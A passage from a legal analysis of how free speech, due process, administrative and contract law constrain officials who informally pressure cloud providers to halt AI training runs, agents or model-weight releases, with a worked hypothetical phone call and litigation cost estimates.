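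The government can also burden speech by burdening the materials used to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because the state had singled out the press. A developer could argue that chips are to a language model what paper and ink are to a newspaper. The comparison is reasonable if an official objects to what the model will output, but it would offer little help to the developer of a model that steers warehouse robots. A court could accept or reject the argument for a language model's training run, so relying on it alone would be risky.

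#### Answering users

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself. He had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

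The judge in the Character AI lawsuit relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett asked there whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation to a large language model. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that defence lawyers would read the judge's phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later. The parties settled, so the judge never gave a final answer.

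Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison share her doubts in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that a model's output is not speech because the model intends nothing, and that users therefore cannot have a free-speech right to receive it. Barthold answers that the right to receive information does not depend on the source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected an American's right to receive Chinese political propaganda by mail without having to request it first.

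Mark and Scher take a middle position. They argue that a model's output does not become speech just because someone receives it, any more than the crash of a falling tree becomes speech because someone hears it. But they expect courts to protect what a person uses a model to say, as with other tools for expression. This reasoning covers an essay that a user requests and publishes, but it fits less well when the user only wants an answer.

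Recent rulings are mixed. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises a decision by a federal court in San Jose that protected platforms' choices to block speech but not their choices to recommend it. By analogy, a model's refusals might be more likely to qualify for protection than its answers. But FIRE et al. cite a March 2026 ruling in which another federal court in California applied First Amendment scrutiny to claims by the AI company xAI. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a case in which free speech protection is also in dispute, over a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University.

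Barthold's argument about listeners is the most persuasive of these. If the First Amendment did not cover a model's answers at all, officials could suppress accurate answers about an election or themselves. A court would probably hold that the Amendment covers ordinary information people seek from a model, though coverage would not protect every answer.

#### Acting on other computers

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software, and some of its actions are plainly conduct rather than speech. Krause noted that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate a programmer's freedom of expression. An official who wants to stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's network has an equally good argument.

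An agent can also publish its user's petition or write to a senator. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. If the law attributes an agent's intrusions to a person, courts may be willing to attribute its petitions to a person too. A provider that rents out bare machines usually cannot tell an agent's petitions from its intrusions, so it may have to stop both.

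#### Publishing the weights

Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, and reason that nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*.

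That overstates *Bernstein*. As Krause notes, the court expressed no opinion on whether object code could be expressive, and *Corley* presumed that the First Amendment covers object code when one programmer shares it with another. Researchers do exchange weights to study and modify them. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that large language models have a "clear claim" to be treated as pure speech. Under Krause's test, a laboratory that releases weights with a paper inviting others to examine them has a fair argument for protection, while a company that sells them as a component for a machine has a weak one.

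In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". If the Court takes the case, its ruling could affect published model weights more directly than the other workloads.

### Rules aimed at conduct

The government can sometimes restrict speech incidentally while regulating something else. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for destroying the card. When an act combines speech and conduct, the government may restrict it under a rule that meets four conditions:

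1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The rule restricts speech no more than is essential to that interest.

*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) helps the government more. Sheriff's deputies found prostitution and other sexual activity at an adult bookshop near Buffalo, New York, and the district attorney sought to close the building for a year under a public health law. The closure would also stop the shop from selling books there, but the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not restrict it, because the law applied to any building and the prostitution had nothing to do with the books. The owners later won under New York's own constitution.

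The Court said First Amendment scrutiny would still apply if expressive conduct had led to the penalty, or if a rule inevitably singled out people engaged in expression. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the case would have been different if officials had used the health law as a pretext for closing a shop because of its books.

If a state ordered every large electricity user to shut down during a heatwave, a training run would stop, but under *Arcara* the developer would have no First Amendment claim. An official who thinks an agent will break into computers also has a reason unrelated to speech. But an official who fears that a model will explain how to make a pathogen is worried about what the model tells people, so *O'Brien*'s lenient test probably would not apply.

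The government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even under a more demanding test than the one in *O'Brien*. The government would find it harder to justify stopping a model's lawful answers along with its dangerous ones.

*O'Brien* and *Arcara* help determine which rules an official could enforce, and therefore which consequences she could honestly mention, but they don't make a threatening phone call lawful. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model, if Congress creates it with proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film licensing to include a prompt decision, quick access to a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. A developer gets none of these safeguards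 when an official makes an informal request to a cloud provider.

### One phone call, four ways

Imagine that a developer is training a language model on 10,000 of a cloud provider's chips. An under secretary at the Commerce Department phones an executive at the provider and asks the company to stop the run, and it does so that evening. Her department can restrict the provider's exports, so the executive takes the call seriously however she words the request.

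Prospective users have little to sue over in any version, because the model is unfinished and nobody is using it yet. Under *Murthy*, people who want to hear someone else's speech need a concrete connection to the speaker to sue. A business that had paid for early access might have one, but its claim would be much weaker than that of a business that lost a working model, as Legion LegalTech did in June. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball asking who "outside the labs" has standing to bring such cases.

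#### A bare warning

In the first call, the official says the model may help criminals attack power stations. She describes the evidence, asks the provider to stop the run and says the decision is the provider's.

The official's request is persuasion, so neither company has a good First Amendment claim. The only harm to the provider came from its own decision. The official's authority over the provider gives her request more weight, but without a threat, that authority is unlikely to make the request coercive.

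The developer can still sue the provider for breach of contract. It would need the contract, the suspension notice and evidence that the provider had no valid ground. Under AWS's standard terms, the official's warning could help the provider show that it reasonably feared a security risk. Under terms like those CoreWeave gave OpenAI, a request that the provider was free to refuse would not justify the suspension. The developer would probably wait at least ten days for a ruling on a request for an emergency order, as Parler did, and a year or more for damages.

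#### A warning with a hint

This time the official adds that the provider's government contracts are "coming up for review" and that her colleagues have been asking about its exports.

A court could easily find an implied threat. The provider could sue to protect itself, though it probably would not. The developer could seek an injunction against the official and would need to prove four things:

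- **The threat.** Notes of the call or the executive's testimony would be the best evidence.
- **Its effect on the provider.** An internal message saying that the run was acceptable until the official called would be very helpful.
- **An aim to suppress speech.** This is the hardest part if the official was worried about attacks on power stations, since a court may see the run as conduct or her concern as unrelated to expression.
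- **A remedy that would work.** The threat must still be affecting the provider's decision, and the provider should ideally be willing to resume service once a court removes it.

The last point makes the provider's cooperation very valuable. A sworn statement that the provider stopped the run because of the call, and would restart it if the threat were gone, would be strong evidence of causation and redressability. The developer might then obtain an injunction in a few weeks, whereas the case could otherwise take months and fail for lack of evidence.

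The JAWBONE Act would make the third element easier if a court treated stopping a training run as a "content action".

#### A response to criticism

In the third call, the official complains that the developer's chief executive called her department incompetent on television. She asks why the provider is "still helping these people".

The developer can now bring a retaliation claim without having to prove that training is speech, because the television interview was plainly speech. Useful evidence would include the official's words, the timing of the call and her lack of interest in similar runs by other developers. The official could defend herself by proving that she would have made the same call without the interview.

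But the official's bad motive may not be enough if she only asked. Officials have wide freedom to criticise people, and several appeals courts are reluctant to treat an official's words as retaliation unless the official threatens punishment. In *Mulligan v. Nichols* (2016), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim over damaging statements by police officials for roughly this reason. The developer's case would therefore be much stronger if the official combined the complaint about the interview with the hint about contracts.

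Anthropic obtained a preliminary injunction 17 days after suing, but this developer also has to show that the call caused the provider to act. If the provider confirms what the official said, the developer could realistically get an injunction in a few weeks. If the provider refuses to talk, the developer may never learn that the provider acted because of the interview.

#### A cutoff under the provider's own policy

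In the last call, the official asks whether the run complies with the provider's acceptable-use policy. The provider reviews the account, decides that the run breaches a rule against harmful activities and suspends it. In its notice, the provider mentions only the policy.

This version is the worst for a claim against the official. Even if the developer discovers the call, the provider can say it enforced its own rule. The developer would need to show that the provider knew about the run beforehand, left similar customers alone or skipped its usual review. An order against the official might also achieve nothing, because the provider could keep the suspension in place under its policy.

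The provider may have a genuine reason of its own. In *Garcia*, the judge let claims against Google proceed, in part because Google had allegedly supplied computing tailored to the chatbot company's needs. A provider that learns of a danger could reasonably worry about similar lawsuits.

The developer of an unfinished model has a better contract claim than Parler did, because the model has no published output. The provider would have to identify something harmful about the training itself or the developer's plans.

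The developer could also uncover the call by suing the provider over the contract and demanding its messages about the suspension. The developer could then add a claim against the official. This would probably take months, and the official might have left office by then.

### Limits that do not depend on speech

A developer whose workload is not speech can base claims on due process, administrative law or contract. Payday lenders brought due process and administrative law claims after losing bank accounts during Operation Choke Point.

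The Justice Department began the operation in 2013 to investigate banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. Bank regulators were also warning about customers they considered risky. In 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had published a list of high-risk businesses that included payday lenders and ammunition sellers. Payday lenders said regulators were privately pressing banks to drop even lenders that obeyed the law.

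A trade association and the lender Advance America sued the FDIC and two other regulators in June 2014. Lending money is not speech, so they argued that the regulators had broken administrative law and denied them due process. A developer would be in a similar position if a court regarded its training run as conduct rather than speech.

#### Administrative law

In 2015 Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed the lenders' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act because the regulators had taken no final action. An action is usually final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Defense Secretary Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic met that requirement, but an under secretary's phone call asking for a favour probably would not.

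Officials also need a statute to order a company to do something. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need new legislation from Congress to run an approval system for AI models. But the official in the example can answer that she ordered nothing and so needed no statutory power. Administrative law therefore constrains officials more when they put their demands in writing, which gives them a reason to make those demands by phone instead.

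#### Due process

Kessler let the lenders' due process claim continue. The lenders said that regulators had branded them as dangerous and caused them to lose the bank accounts they needed to operate. Like Anthropic's claim, theirs combined damage to reputation with the loss of a legal right, a theory known as "stigma plus". The lenders could also succeed if the regulators had effectively shut them out of their trade.

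In February 2017 Kessler refused a preliminary injunction because the lenders had not shown that they were likely to win. They had evidence that regulators disliked their business and that banks had dropped them, but they struggled to show that one led to the other. The case settled in May 2019, almost five years after it began. The FDIC acknowledged that some employees had acted contrary to its policies, and it restated its policy against pressuring banks to drop lawful customers.

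A developer would have a similar problem. Losing one cloud provider does not shut it out of the AI business if another will take it. If the official phoned Amazon, Microsoft and Google and all three refused the developer, its claim would be much stronger.

The developer could also argue that it had a right to the computers themselves. Mark and Scher advise regulators to specify what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. A contract creates only a weak entitlement if the provider can end it without a reason on 30 days' notice, and a better one if it reserves chips for three years and lets the provider cancel only for a serious breach.

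#### Contract and interference

The contract binds the provider, but the developer might also sue the official for interfering with it. State law often allows such a claim against a private person who wrongfully persuades a company to break a contract. The claim usually fails against a federal official. If she was acting within the scope of her job, federal law replaces her with the United States as the defendant, and the Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow claims for "interference with contract rights".

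A contract clause like the one OpenAI negotiated with CoreWeave is therefore the most dependable protection, because it applies whether or not training counts as speech and whether or not the official made a threat. Small developers rarely have the bargaining power to get one.

### Do the limits come too late?

A developer may run out of money before a court rules. The table applies the waiting times from four real cases to the 10,000 chips in the example. It assumes the developer has reserved the chips at $3 per chip-hour and must keep paying while they sit idle, which costs $720,000 a day.

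| Case | Time from lawsuit to emergency ruling | Result | Cost of idle chips over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged stalker's ChatGPT account | About a week | Granted | About $5 million |
| Parler against Amazon | 10 days | Refused | $7.2 million |
| Anthropic against the Pentagon | 17 days | Granted | $12.2 million |
| Rosado and Kreisau against Bondi | 65 days | Granted | $46.8 million |

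The quickest ruling is also the least encouraging for a developer. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an account suspended after a woman said its owner was using ChatGPT to harass her. The order preserved an existing suspension, while a developer would be asking a court to reverse one, which judges are usually more cautious about doing.

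This objection has some answers. A stopped training run is easier to recover than a social network that is losing its users, provided the developer has a recent checkpoint elsewhere. A lawsuit can also change behaviour before anyone wins it, as Nayara's lawsuit against Microsoft may have done. Each ruling also makes it harder for later officials to claim that the law was unclear.

These answers help large developers most. A company with savings and several providers can survive for two months and may deter officials by suing. The objection is largely correct for a small developer with one provider and no evidence of the call. The developer's legal rights are unlikely to save the run, although they may eventually lead to some compensation from the provider.

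### Would the limits discourage urgent warnings?

Officials sometimes learn about a danger before the provider or developer does. If they fear lawsuits, they may stay silent or spend hours consulting lawyers while an attack is under way.

There is evidence for this concern. The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that the State Department had cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook about election preparations and hacking threats, one day after Judge Doughty restricted officials' contacts with social media companies. The department cancelled even though his order had exceptions for national security threats and malicious cyber activity.

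Doughty's injunction covered even polite encouragement, but under *Vullo* an official may still share her evidence and strongly recommend a cutoff. She can quickly reduce the risk of misunderstanding by confirming the call in writing, saying that the request is voluntary and leaving contracts and investigations out of the conversation. Telling the developer as well would often help, since it knows more about the model than the provider does and may be able to fix the problem without stopping the run.

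If the provider refuses and the danger is real, the official can seek a formal order. When officials have a statute to cite, an order can come as quickly as Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Even the strict rule against government bans on publication has an exception for speech that poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, according to Mark and Scher.

The harder case is an emergency that no statute covers. Lutnick had to stretch export controls to stop models in use inside the United States, and he would have had even less authority over a training run by a company with no foreign staff. Officials in that position may feel that only a threat will work. A narrow emergency law would be better than tolerating threats, because it could let officials act within hours and still require them to justify the shutdown to a judge within days.
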